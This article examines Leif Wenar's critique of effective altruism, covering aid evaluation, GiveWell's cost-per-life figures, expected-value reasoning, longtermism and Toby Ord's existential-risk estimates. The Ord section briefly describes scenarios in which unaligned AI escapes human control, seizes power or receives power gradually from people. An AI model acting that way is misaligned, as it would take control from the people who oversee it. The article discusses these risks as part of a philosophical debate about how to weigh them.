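# Leif Wenar's critique of expected-value reasoning, longtermism and AI risk priorities

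## Wenar and the ideas he criticises

Leif Wenar is an American political philosopher at Stanford University and a prominent academic critic of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. He shares the movement's concern for distant strangers, but mostly objects to its confidence in exact figures based on thin evidence and in plans for a future too remote for anyone to learn from the results and correct their mistakes.

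Wenar took his first degree at Stanford and his doctorate at Harvard. He told Chillmon in *World-First Ethics*, an interview for Stanford's philosophy department, that his teachers at Harvard included John Rawls, Robert Nozick, Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen. He recalled that most of them had been thinking about justice within a single country, while the problems that seemed most urgent to him (poverty, war, climate change) crossed borders. He held the chair of Philosophy and Law at King's College London from 2008 to 2020 and then returned to Stanford, where he directs the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. In the same interview he named artificial intelligence as one of the Center's main themes, so he does not dismiss AI as unimportant.

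His best-known book, *Blood Oil* (2016), is about the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil, metals or gems to suffer oppression and war. In a lecture on the book, Wenar blamed an old rule of international trade under which ordinary purchases send money to authoritarians and armed groups. When someone buys a phone, for example, some of the money may pass through a chain of strangers to a militia. Wenar has a similar worry about charity.

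He set out that worry in "Poverty Is No Pond", a chapter published in 2011. *Wired* published his essay "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" on 27 March 2024. His *Open Letter to Young EAs* followed later that year, and he says he wrote it because of the responses he had received from young people in the movement. He also discussed the *Wired* essay on the podcast Philosophically Speaking, whose hosts, Jeffrey Howard and Emily McTernan, billed the episode as an explanation of why EA misleads us about our duties to the global poor and to the future.

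### "Poverty Is No Pond"

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy your clothes, but obviously you should do it. Singer drew a general principle from this: if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to. He added that aid agencies can prevent deaths cheaply, and concluded that affluent people must give away a good deal of their money.

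In *Poverty Is No Pond*, Wenar (2011) challenged the claim about aid agencies. He argued that an affluent person needs an answer to what he called the Donor's Question: how will each dollar I give, or each hour I spend campaigning, affect the long-term well-being of people in other countries? He thought an informed, reasonable estimate would be enough, but argued that donors cannot get even that.

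One problem with aid is that powerful people in the places it enters can capture it. Wenar cites a study of Ugandan school funding which found that schools received 13 percent of the grants meant for them over four years, while local officials took the rest. In Ethiopia, during a decade of heavy food aid, fewer than 23 percent of households short of food received any of it. Much of the aid went to households that had enough food. They resold it, which lowered prices and discouraged local farmers from growing more.

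Aid projects are also hard to evaluate. One project in Kenya replaced textbooks with flip-charts. An early analysis estimated that the charts raised test scores by 20 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread), and another put the gain at 5 percent. When researchers ran a randomised trial, comparing schools with a control group, they found no evidence of improvement. Wenar approves of randomised trials but points out that even a good one usually measures immediate results. It can show how many families slept under bednets, but it provides very little information about whether the project contributed to corruption or let a government neglect its own health service.

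He then criticised an estimate by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that later became closely associated with EA. GiveWell had estimated that donors to PSI, an organisation selling subsidised bednets in Africa, could save a life for between $623 and $2,367, and had settled on $820. According to Wenar, the calculation used four inputs, all supplied by PSI: the number of nets distributed, the probability that people used them, the probability that a net in use saved a life, and the budget. It left out the counterfactual impact of the gift, which is the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened otherwise. Another agency might have handed out the same nets, or a large funder might have covered the gap if private donors had stayed away. A trial in Kenya also suggested that charging for nets greatly reduces the number of people who take them, so a donation to PSI might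 even have done less good than the same money elsewhere.

Wenar concluded that some aid probably leaves some people worse off, even where it helps overall, and that donors can hardly estimate its total effect reliably. He replaced the pond in the thought experiment with a lake that has a crowded pier. You give cash to a stranger who may try to save some drowning children, but has to push through a party on the pier, which has no railings, to reach them. Wenar expressly declined to judge whether aid does more good than harm, and he condemned using uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing.

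The conclusion that estimates are unreliable is more damaging to expected-value reasoning than the conclusion that some people are harmed. A calculation can include those harms as negative values. Some moral philosophers will object that benefits to one person do not cancel injuries to another, but the total can still be calculated. Unreliable estimates put every value in doubt, including the negative ones.

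Some years later, *Risky Giving*, a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, took up the point about harm. It argued that Singer had always meant "sacrifice" to cover wrongs done to others, which Wenar partly concedes in a footnote. It also argued that people are ordinarily permitted to take small risks. A parent, for example, may drive two children six hours to Disneyland, although the drive carries some chance of killing them. By the same reasoning, a donor may impose a comparable risk of merely economic harm by giving $50, enough to treat 100 children for worms. That seems right as far as it goes, but the post offers the size of the risk as a wager, and Wenar was asking whether anyone knows how large the risk is.

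*On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024), a response on the academic blog Crooked Timber, accepts the pond as a model of our immediate duties but rejects it as a model of development. Billions of people have left extreme poverty in the past half century, and outside charity was not among the main causes. Wenar had said much the same about China. This is a fair reminder of scale, but it does not address what a donor with $820 should do.

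### Expected value

Near the end of his chapter Wenar asks readers whether they want to adopt what he calls a "maximum expected gain" principle, on which one should act whenever the total benefits look larger than the total harms. Effective altruists commonly reason in a more exact form of this. The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

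EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here each *p* is the probability of an outcome and each *v* its value. Suppose a project has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives. Someone who ranks options by expected value will prefer it to a project that saves five people for certain, even though the first project has a 99 percent chance of saving nobody.

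The ranking depends heavily on that 1 percent. If the true chance is one in a thousand, the expected value drops to a single life and the safe project ranks higher. This hardly matters for a lottery or a well-studied vaccine, because a long record establishes the probability. Without such a record, the probability is somebody's judgment, which can easily be off by a factor of ten without anyone noticing.

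The values in an expected-value calculation need a source, as the probabilities do. Wenar remarked in The Stanford Daily's *Leif Wenar ’87 applies ethical truths in an imperfect world* (2025) that cost-benefit analysis always assumes some particular account of what is good. His own account, which he calls unity theory, differs greatly from counting lives saved. It locates goodness in unity with the world, with each other and with ourselves, and rejects the assumption that goodness comes to individuals one at a time. His objection to the numbers does not depend on this theory, since someone who thinks lives saved are all that matters can still ask where the probabilities came from.

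### Longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its best-known popular defence is *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in EA. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of the book, lists the three premises on which MacAskill rests his case:

1. Future people count.
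2. There could be lots of them.
3. We can make their lives go better.

MacAskill supports the first claim with an example from Parfit. A hiker who drops broken glass on a path, where a child will later cut herself, has done something equally bad whether the child comes next week or in a hundred years. For the third claim, he proposes assessing a long-term effect by multiplying its significance (how good or bad it is on average), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether, and for how long, it would have happened anyway). Contingency is the idea of counterfactual impact applied over centuries.

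MacAskill thinks the premises are simple and not very controversial. Plant disagrees, and he is plainly right that our ability to help a large group of people does not show that helping them is a key priority. By the same reasoning, helping philosophers would be a key priority. The argument also needs to compare the future with rival claims such as global poverty, and Plant finds no such comparison in the book. He also questions the use of the word "people". Someone on the other side of the world exists whatever we do, whereas most people of the far future are hypothetical, and which of them ever exist depends on our choices. MacAskill's answer relies on the Total View, which many philosophers reject. It holds that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so adding happy lives makes the world better.

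In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a bolder thesis, strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in our most important choices today. Thornley, summarising the paper, separates a claim about value (far-future effects matter most to how good our actions are) from a claim about duty (they matter most to what we should do). Someone could accept the claim about value but resist the claim about duty, for instance by holding that we owe more to people alive now.

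The argument's strength depends on how long humanity could survive. Recorded history covers some 5,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill note that humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, and that the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years. Assuming, for illustration, ten billion lives a century, 200,000 years would include 20 trillion lives. An action that lowers the chance of imminent extinction by one part in a billion would then have an expected value of 20,000 lives. Very few charities could match that, and nobody could observe such a small change in the risk.

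In a companion chapter, *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) list actions they think can reasonably be expected to help, including reducing extinction risk and guiding the development of artificial intelligence. They conclude that we are morally required to take these actions because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. This is very close to Singer's pond argument, with future generations in place of the child, and it raises a harder form of the Donor's Question.

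### Ord's estimates

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as an irreversible collapse or tyranny. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various hazards would cause such a catastrophe within the next hundred years. He put the chance at about 1 in 10 for "unaligned" AI, meaning AI that escapes human control or works against human values. His estimates were about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 for naturally arising pandemics. He also gave about 1 in 30 to human-made dangers that nobody has yet foreseen, which shows that these numbers are degrees of belief and do not come from counting past cases.

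Ord asked readers not to treat the figures as precise or completely objective, and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means anything from about 1 in 30 to 3 in 10. He started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there was roughly an even chance that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task would arrive within the century. If all the risk comes from such systems, his 1 in 10 implies about a 1 in 5 chance that their arrival ends in catastrophe. It is less clear what the 1 in 10 covers, because Ord concentrates on an AI system seizing control but also mentions a slow handover of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of AI by people.

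He also responded to sceptics who put the risk from AI at only 1 in 100. He argued that it would not take much evidence to move someone between that figure and his own of 1 in 10, and that the risk would be a key global priority at either level. If he is right, the case for working on AI risk holds even if his estimate is ten times too high. A large enough error would still defeat it, and how far off such estimates might be is in dispute.

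In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord reassessed the main risks. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because emissions were no longer following the worst pathway and partly because scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen, given the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the withdrawal of a donor that had provided about 45 percent of the field's funding. He saw mixed changes in AI risk. The scenario in his book was based on game-playing agents, which had since given way to language models. These are not inherently agents, and they have absorbed a great deal about human values from human writing. But he expected people to be able to build powerful agents from them, and the world's largest companies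 had joined the race. Estimates of this kind therefore do change with evidence, more readily for climate, where there are measurements to revise, than for AI.

### From poverty to existential risk

Singer's argument and GiveWell's prices both belong to an effective altruism concerned with global poverty. Plant reports that MacAskill, in his book, says he too once thought doing the most good meant helping the global poor, until others persuaded him of longtermism. Around the time *The Precipice* appeared, 80,000 Hours, which advises people in the movement on careers, was recommending seven problems to work on. They included artificial intelligence, biological catastrophe and nuclear security, but not global poverty. People could move from global poverty to these problems without changing their method. If you rank causes by the expected number of people they help, and count future people equally,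 then bednets have to compete with projects that could help trillions. The evidence does change, since one can at least count nets and deaths from malaria.

Wenar's essay came out around the time Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was sentenced after a jury convicted him of fraud. He had been one of the movement's most famous donors and had presented his business as a way of earning money to give away. His crimes made outsiders more willing to hear a general charge, that people who believe enormous amounts of good depend on their decisions may stop looking hard at the harm they do along the way. They also embarrassed the movement, which prided itself on checking how donations were used but had evidently not looked carefully enough at the source of his. They are not evidence about whether Ord's 1 in 10 is too high or what a bednet achieves.

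## Wenar's case against precise numbers and distant goals

Effective altruists put numbers on what a bednet achieves and how likely AI is to end in catastrophe. Wenar's main complaint is that the movement hypes "precise numbers based on weak evidence".

In its strongest form, Wenar's argument is roughly as follows. An exact figure persuades people partly because it is exact, and they cannot see the guesses behind it. Its producers usually admit to the guesses, but in places where donors seldom look. This would do little harm if outsiders or events regularly corrected the guesses, but mostly effective altruists check them with one another. Correction also becomes rarer as the goal becomes more distant, and for the far future there is none. This last step matters most for AI, but it is the part of the argument that Wenar's readers quote least.

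### A ton of carbon for a dollar

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill tells readers who worry about the environment that they can do far more by donating than by recycling or changing their diet. His example is the Clean Air Task Force, an American lobbying group. He says a $3,000 donation to the group reduces carbon emissions by 3,000 metric tons a year.

In a passage that a reader copied onto the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Wenar traced this figure to a single report on climate charities. It was written by one of Ord's research assistants, who had recently finished a PhD and had no obvious experience in climate, energy or policy. The assistant chose carbon capture and storage (trapping carbon dioxide from power plants and factories and burying it) as the best intervention, and found that the task force had lobbied for it. He then asked people at the task force, some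 of its funders and some unnamed sources how successful its best campaigns had been. He combined their answers with best guesses and rough calculations, using a method in which he was "not completely confident".

The report was Halstead's *Climate change* (2018), written for Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. Any such figure combines at least three guesses: how many tons a policy will avert, how much of the policy's success the lobbyists caused, and how much the next dollar will achieve compared with earlier ones. If each guess is three times too high, the result is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times too high, and $3,000 averts about 110 tons instead of 3,000. One person made all three guesses after talking to people who believed in the charity, so the errors probably aren't independent and are more likely to run in the same direction.

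Halstead was fairly open about how rough his work was. When Founders Pledge announced the report in *New research on effective climate charities*, an employee of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in the United States replied with a long list of criticisms. The critic thought the task force would have been an excellent choice five to twenty years earlier, but expected further donations to achieve very little, because nuclear and fossil-fuel plants were losing to renewables on cost. The critic also noted that Drawdown, another research project, put nuclear power's potential savings at 16 billion tons of carbon dioxide, while Halstead put them at 136 billion. Halstead called his own model "an admittedly crude attempt" at a roughly correct figure. He thought the task force's nuclear project would probably fail, but that even a small chance of cheap nuclear power in many countries made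 it worth backing. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and the small chance was his own judgment. A reader who saw only "3,000 metric tons per year" would not know that two well-informed people disagreed about whether another dollar would do much at all.

After the *Wired* essay came out, a commenter who works on climate within the movement said that MacAskill deserved the criticism and that the 2018 report was a terrible basis for a price of a dollar a ton. A climate specialist who had joined Founders Pledge in 2019 agreed that MacAskill should not have used the report as his primary evidence, and recalled advising against it. The specialist had suggested arguing instead from advocacy's leverage and the new technology it can bring about.

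But the specialist rejected the wider charge against Founders Pledge. The specialist said the organisation had not used the estimate since at least 2020 and had corrected a separate analysis of forest protection, which, according to the commenter, had understated costs at least tenfold. The commenter replied that the organisation's newer reports still relied on speculation and on claims made by the groups it funds.

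Wenar is right about this figure, since even a specialist from the organisation that produced it does not defend MacAskill's use of it. The wider charge is harder to settle. Someone inside the movement noticed the problem, by their own account before the book appeared, but the book still included the figure. Founders Pledge was still recommending the task force in its guidance for 2025, so it has stayed confident in the charity even though the estimate has not held up. The estimate also remained in use. A fundraising page that cited Founders Pledge in 2024 told donors that €50 would avoid 50 tons of emissions, as much as 2,500 trees absorb in a year.

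### Plain headlines and hedged details

Wenar thinks MacAskill had done something similar in an earlier book, an introduction to EA for a general audience with a chapter called "How you can save hundreds of lives". Leiter Reports' *Philosopher Leif Wenar on effective (i.e., short-term, measurable) altruism* (2024), a blog post that calls the essay "basically right", reproduces the passage. MacAskill answers sceptics about aid by pointing out that life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 36.7 years in 1950 to 56, although the world had spent only a tiny amount on aid. Wenar objects that even aid's biggest supporters would not credit it with the whole rise, and that MacAskill's qualifications come afterwards and continue into the footnotes. MacAskill never states that aid caused the rise, but he puts the two facts next to each other in a defence of aid, and most readers will infer that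 it did.

Wenar finds the same pattern at GiveWell, which by 2024 estimated that saving a life cost about $4,500. In his letter he writes that this estimate has many premises that GiveWell itself says depend on guesswork, and that it conflicts with some of the literature in development economics. A reader reasonably complained that he does not say which literature. In the essay he cites a subsection of GiveWell's analysis of a vaccination charity, which records that a robber looking for the charity's cash had killed two people and abducted two children. He points out that GiveWell's front page gives only the number of lives it thinks it has saved. He thinks a more honest page would also give the number of deaths it believes it has caused.

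GiveWell replied that its recommendations already allow for side effects, and that most if not all of Wenar's information was publicly available on its website. This answers a charge of concealment well, but it is a weaker reply to a complaint about emphasis, since Wenar's point was that donors see the headline and miss the subsection. His examples also differ in the strength of their evidence. Researchers have tested bednets in randomised trials, whereas Halstead had to rely on interviews and his own judgment to estimate the effects of lobbying. Both figures come with caveats, but the bednet figure deserves more trust.

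### Who gets the credit

In the first half of the letter, Wenar makes another objection to GiveWell's figure, and it is the weakest part of his case. Many people help to save a child with a bednet, including the inventors, the manufacturers, the aid workers who deliver it and the mother who hangs it up. He argues that a donor has saved few lives if all these people share the credit, and none if it all goes to the last person in the chain.

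Several readers in the forum discussion of the *Open Letter to Young EAs* answered that Parfit had refuted this way of counting decades ago. Suppose four people can rescue a hundred others, but only if all four go, and one of the four could save fifty people alone. If each rescuer gets an equal share of the credit, that person would save 25 by joining the rescue and 50 by leaving, and so should leave, even though the hundred would then die. The decision should instead depend on the difference the person makes, which for joining the rescue is all hundred lives. *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique Of Effective Altruism* gives the example of a court that decides a case by five votes to four, where each judge in the majority caused the result. Another reader pointed out that even if donors deserved only 1 percent of the credit for saving an estimated 200,000 lives, that would still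 be 2,000 lives.

Wenar himself had used the right test in 2011, when he criticised GiveWell for ignoring what would have happened without the gift. His point about credit is still partly right. If a donor, a charity and an evaluator each claim to have saved the same life, their claims add up to more lives than the nets saved. Donors can also come to see themselves as heroes and forget the aid workers. But these are faults in how people talk about their giving, and the estimate could still be correct.

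### Groupthink

Shaky numbers needn't do much damage if something keeps correcting them. Wenar thinks effective altruists lack feedback from the world that shows whether an estimate or a project was right. He says they test their reasoning by debating one another on blogs and message boards, which often makes it worse. In his account, the winning views are typically those "stated the most confidently by the EA with higher status".

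A junior person with good evidence can win an argument against a senior one if results settle it. Otherwise, people have to judge by other signs, such as who sounds sure and who is widely respected. Newcomers can then learn which opinions earn respect, and those who disagree may leave or keep quiet. In the letter, Wenar lists warning signs of such a group: its members look to one another for confirmation, attack the credibility of outsiders and distort what critics say. He also tells readers to ask themselves whether they fear losing friends for questioning certain things about EA.

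In this passage Wenar appeals only to "the basic laws of sociology", so he asserts groupthink more than he demonstrates it. There is some evidence for it on the forum, which gives more voting power to members whose posts have earned more approval. Enough members voted his letter down that one person looking for it on the home page could not find it. One commenter argued that the movement had made progress mainly by talking among its own members and close neighbours, and that critics like Wenar had probably done more harm than good by polarising people and wasting their attention. Another warned that members who judge outsiders only on the points they already understand risk creating an echo chamber.

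But this is also where a government energy researcher criticised Halstead's report at length, and where a Founders Pledge specialist publicly admitted a mistake. Cotton-Barratt wrote in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's quick takes* that the letter had significant flaws but that people thinking about the ideal shape of EA should read it. People caught in groupthink do not usually recommend their critics. The climate figure better fits a narrower version of Wenar's claim. If the specialist remembers correctly, a famous member of the movement published a number that someone who knew the subject better had advised him not to use. This is only one case, but in it status seems to have counted for more than knowledge.

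### Knowing enough

The 17-page open letter moves gradually from criticism to advice. Wenar thinks effective altruists fail to ask a question that Socrates would have put to them: "Do I know enough about what I'm talking about" to make recommendations when the stakes for other people are high? This is the most useful form of his charge of hubris. A young person can be clever, sincere and good with spreadsheets and still not know enough to make such recommendations.

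Wenar's remedy is good judgment, which he thinks people acquire through broad experience and by testing their beliefs against the world. The letter's section "Feedback from reality" begins on page 12, and some readers who disliked the rest found the later pages more valuable. He also recommends an exercise he calls the nearest test, in which you vividly imagine the harm your decision could do. Critics objected that he doesn't ask anyone to imagine the harm of doing nothing.

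One reader followed Wenar's advice and looked for sources on bednets outside EA. According to the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, nets account for an estimated two-thirds of the fall in malaria cases over recent decades, and most of the nets came from large funders such as the Global Fund, the US government and UNICEF. The reader concluded that if effective altruists do not know enough to pay for bednets, neither do these organisations. This seems right. Wenar's question is a good one, but effective altruists have an answer to it on bednets.

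Wenar's explanation of why they fail to ask it is weaker. He calls MacAskill "shameless". He recounts a dinner at which he harangued Ord about the complexity of aid and saw Ord's eyes glaze over. He concludes that Ord wanted to be the hero by being smart and was thinking "They're trying to stop me." Wenar admits that he had once wanted to be that hero himself, and says he harangued Ord partly out of shame at his younger self. That makes the story more sympathetic, but it is better evidence about Wenar than about Ord, whose glazed look could have been boredom rather than conceit.

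Even a correct guess about Ord's motives would not show that any of his numbers are wrong. Whether the person who made an estimate is vain or inexperienced matters only when we cannot check the estimate and have to trust their judgment. It is then fair to ask how they acquired that judgment and whether anyone ever tells them they are wrong.

### Longtermism and AI

For this reason the argument should be strongest against longtermism. Even a climate lobbyist can see whether a law passes, but nobody can observe a tiny change in the chance of extinction. So if effective altruists tend to drift towards the opinions of their most confident members, they will have no results to correct them.

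That reconstruction goes further than anything readers quote from Wenar. One reader listed among the essay's good points that longtermism has no feedback mechanism and is therefore entirely speculative. Another only skimmed this part of the essay, finding it to be conjecture and vitriol. Wenar clearly objects to longtermism, and at least one reader took the lack of feedback to be a main reason. It is less clear how he argues for this objection, or whether he thinks the lack of feedback defeats every claim about the far future or only the precise ones. In the letter he also complains that EA organisations report intermediate steps instead of results. A sympathetic reader thought this was true of longtermist projects but unfair to global health and animal projects, which often do report results.

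None of these readers attributes to Wenar any claim about the risk from AI, such as whether Ord's 1 in 10 is right or whether people should work on the problem. Others have drawn conclusions about AI for him. One commenter reported that Guillaume Verdon, a leader of a movement that wants AI to advance faster, shared the essay with the words "It's over. We won." Yet Wenar's question also applies to people who are building AI. A reader of the letter wrote that it would be "simply amazing" if nobody could do anything in AI without first satisfying disinterested experts that they knew enough, and that much of AI policy could be seen as an attempt to bring this about. The same reader doubted that AI companies would ask the question unprompted, because they have strong financial reasons to move fast.

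## The defence of rough estimates

Wenar asks whether effective altruists know enough to make recommendations. Their defenders reply that donors have to choose somehow, and that a rough number used sensibly is better than none. The philosopher Richard Chappell argues this at length. In the forum discussion of the *Open Letter to Young EAs*, he referred Wenar to his post "Good Judgment with Numbers" (September 2024), which criticises Wenar as too dismissive of quantitative tools.

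### Using numbers without obeying them

Chappell thinks many critics of EA assume that you must either follow a calculation wherever it leads or ignore it. In his view, they accuse effective altruists of calculating blindly, point out that this is foolish, and conclude that they may ignore the numbers. He thinks Wenar makes the same assumption in criticising GiveWell. Wenar quoted hedges from GiveWell's own pages, including "very limited data" and "we are highly uncertain", yet accused it of projecting absolute confidence. Chappell replies that giving a number does not imply confidence in it. GiveWell gives its best estimate, tells anyone who reads further how uncertain that estimate is, and treats the calculation as one input into its recommendation.

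He also thinks people should reject some numbers outright. You can be sure that a proof that 1 = 0 contains a mistake before you find it. A calculation that favours theft or murder deserves similar but weaker suspicion, as does an argument that global nuclear war would be best for the long-term future. But he thinks it is even easier to go wrong by ignoring numbers. By his figures, training a guide dog costs $50,000, while restoring the sight of someone with trachoma, an eye infection, can cost $50, so the price of one dog would help a thousand people. Even if the treatment cost twenty times as much, the money would still help fifty, so a very rough estimate can still settle the choice.

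This is right, but it answers a cruder objection than Wenar's. He objected to precise numbers based on weak evidence, and in 2011 he wrote that an informed, reasonable estimate would be enough for a donor. He also agrees that final decisions should rest on judgment, and Chappell told him that he appreciated the part of the letter about this. Wenar and Chappell disagree about how much judgment the movement shows in practice, and an account of how people ought to use numbers can't settle that.

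### Figures that lose their error ranges

A commenter on Chappell's post thought one version of Wenar's complaint was still fair. The movement's page on the Against Malaria Foundation, a bednet charity, repeated GiveWell's estimate that the charity saves a life for $5,500. The commenter could not tell from that sentence whether GiveWell thought the true cost lay between $5,000 and $6,000 or between $2,000 and $9,000. The commenter said that many people then repeat such figures as if they were objectively correct.

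Chappell disagreed, arguing that the sentence contained the words "estimates" and "about", that anyone who wanted the details could look them up, and that a casual donor mainly needs the best estimate. He compared the sentence to simple public health messages that encourage vaccination without listing the caveats.

Another commenter took a position between the two, which is more convincing than either. If a mechanic estimates $1,000 for a repair, you should be prepared for a bill of $1,200 but can fairly be upset by one for $2,000. If the bill could fall anywhere from $500 to $50,000, the mechanic would have to tell you. GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life probably passes this test, since readers expect some imprecision in such a figure, but MacAskill's estimate of a dollar a ton for the Clean Air Task Force does not.

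Someone else asked whether "best estimate" means the expected value or the most likely result. For a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people, the expected value is ten lives saved, but the most likely result is none. Chappell did not know which of the two GiveWell reports, but doubted that they differ much for the relatively safe bets it recommends. For long shots, he thought it important to tell donors what they are backing, because many are not comfortable with such bets. This is a substantial concession to Wenar, since donors who see only a price per life or per ton cannot know that the most likely result is nothing.

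### Pulling weak estimates back

Chappell also relies on an argument that GiveWell made long before Wenar's essay. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) against people who trusted calculations more than he did. One of his examples was MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, who worked with Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge part of their income. MacAskill had argued that donors could support a deworming charity without examining its other programmes, because it spent 74 percent of its money on programmes that bought a year of healthy life for $3.40, and the cost would rise only to $4.60 even if it wasted the rest. Karnofsky objected that this argument took the $3.40 estimate literally.

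Taking rough figures literally can have strange results. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but your wild guess is that giving the same $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. Ranking the options by these figures alone implies that you should let the child drown.

Karnofsky's remedy is to start with a prior, meaning what you would expect of a project before seeing the estimate, and to adjust it only as far as the estimate's reliability warrants. People already do this with reviews. Most would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. By that rule, the first restaurant would score 4.70 and the second 3.97.

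Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for charities. He assumed that the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The adjusted value is then an average of the prior and the estimate, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance, the square of its standard deviation:

adjusted value = (m/s² + e/t²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/t²)

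Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, *e* is the estimate, and *t* is the standard deviation of its error.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, in some unit of good. Someone estimates that a project is worth 100, with a standard deviation of 50. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/2,500, so the adjusted value is about 1.04. A second project has an estimate of only 10, but with a standard deviation of 1. Prior and estimate now count equally, so the adjusted value is 5.5, more than five times that of the first project.

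GiveWell can therefore prefer solid evidence of considerable good to weak evidence of enormous good without giving up expected value as a goal. It describes its prior as unusually pessimistic, meaning that without strong evidence it assumes a charity is falling far short of what it promises donors. It came to recommend deworming charities, but according to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, it removed them from its list of top charities because it was more uncertain about them than about the others. It wanted a high likelihood of significant impact rather than a lower likelihood of enormous impact, so it did not simply follow the estimates in its spreadsheets.

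The same rule sharply reduces speculative figures. Karnofsky applied it to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to harm a vast number of people by magic unless you hand over a few dollars. A simple expected-value calculation favours paying, because however unlikely the threat is, some number of victims is large enough to outweigh the improbability. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is X with an error as large as X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), or just under 1/X. A claim of 10 is then worth about a tenth, and a claim of a million about a millionth. Simply discounting the claim for its improbability leaves its value much too high. Someone who thinks the claim of a million has a 99.99 percent chance of being worthless still values it at 100.

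Karnofsky had also met many people who argued that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because with so much at stake "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. He rejected this argument, though not the charities themselves. The argument resembles the calculation that lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a billion is worth 20,000 lives. Anyone who defends GiveWell with this rule should also apply it to that calculation, and a bell-curve prior would reduce the estimate of 20,000 lives to almost nothing.

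Ord replied in the comments that he accepted the general principle: someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next, because the average is 100. But he thought a bell curve was the wrong prior for cases like the mugging. The choice of prior matters a great deal. If 99 projects in 100 are worth 1 and the other is worth 100, the estimate of 100 with a standard deviation of 50, which hardly moved the earlier prior, raises the expected value from about 2 to about 7.6. So people who believe that a few projects achieve enormous good can take large estimates more seriously. Karnofsky still thought the bell curve was a reasonable approximation for existential risk, and said most of his argument did not depend on it.

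The adjustment therefore moves some of the guesswork from the estimate into the prior. Another commenter, David Barry, took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described the top 5 percent of charities treating a parasitic disease. A typical one of those charities then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 percent differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. Karnofsky admitted that he could not usefully write down his own prior. He relied on intuition, knew that this could become an excuse for believing what one wants, and hoped that discussion would correct him. Wenar's worry about groupthink applies here, because an assumption shared by everyone in a movement will seem like common sense to them.

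Amodei made a similar complaint to Wenar's. He wrote that the language of expected value has a "dangerously seductive quality", since the caveats seem to disappear once you see the numbers. He thought calculations could inform decisions but rarely settled them, and he doubted that detailed models could help anyone choose between aid and reducing global catastrophic risks, most of which he considered poorly understood. Ord acknowledged that Giving What We Can quoted raw figures to the public because it had no adjusted ones. GiveWell's rule is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists cannot handle weak evidence, but it does not help donors who see only the raw figure.

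### Harms from acting and from failing to act

Chappell's harshest objection is that Wenar engages in "moral misdirection", which means drawing an audience's attention away from more important moral truths, even if every sentence is accurate. His example is a campaigner who dwells on the rare side effects of vaccines and hardly mentions the disease. He thinks Wenar did the same with aid, by asking readers to picture someone dear to them suffering because of their decision to act, but never to picture the child who dies of malaria if they do nothing.

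In *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people*, the economist John Q (2024) compared the benefits of aid with its cost, using deliberately pessimistic numbers. He assumed that the roughly one trillion dollars of aid since the end of colonial rule had added just one year to African life expectancy and achieved nothing else. That would still be at least a billion years of life, at about $1,000 each. He estimated that an extra year of life costs at least $50,000 in rich countries. On these numbers, even modest success would justify the money spent on aid.

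Wenar's examples of harm look small beside such benefits. He pointed out that people use bednets for fishing. But in randomised trials researchers compare everyone who was offered nets with everyone who was not, so the measured fall in deaths already allows for nets used for fishing. In one Kenyan trial, people used only about 66 percent of the nets as intended. A review of five trials found that nets cut child deaths by 17 percent. The trials did not measure damage to fisheries, for which there is little evidence either way.

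The killings by a robber looking for a vaccination charity's cash make little difference to the charity's cost of saving a life. GiveWell put that cost at $4,559, so $100,000 saves about 22 people. Even if robbers killed two people for every $100,000 donated, which is absurdly high, the cost would rise only to about $5,000. Wenar wrote that GiveWell leaves out many well-known harms, while GiveWell wrote that it allows for them. Both can be true, because GiveWell examines some effects and then leaves them out of the calculation as too small or unlikely. It also leaves out some indirect benefits.

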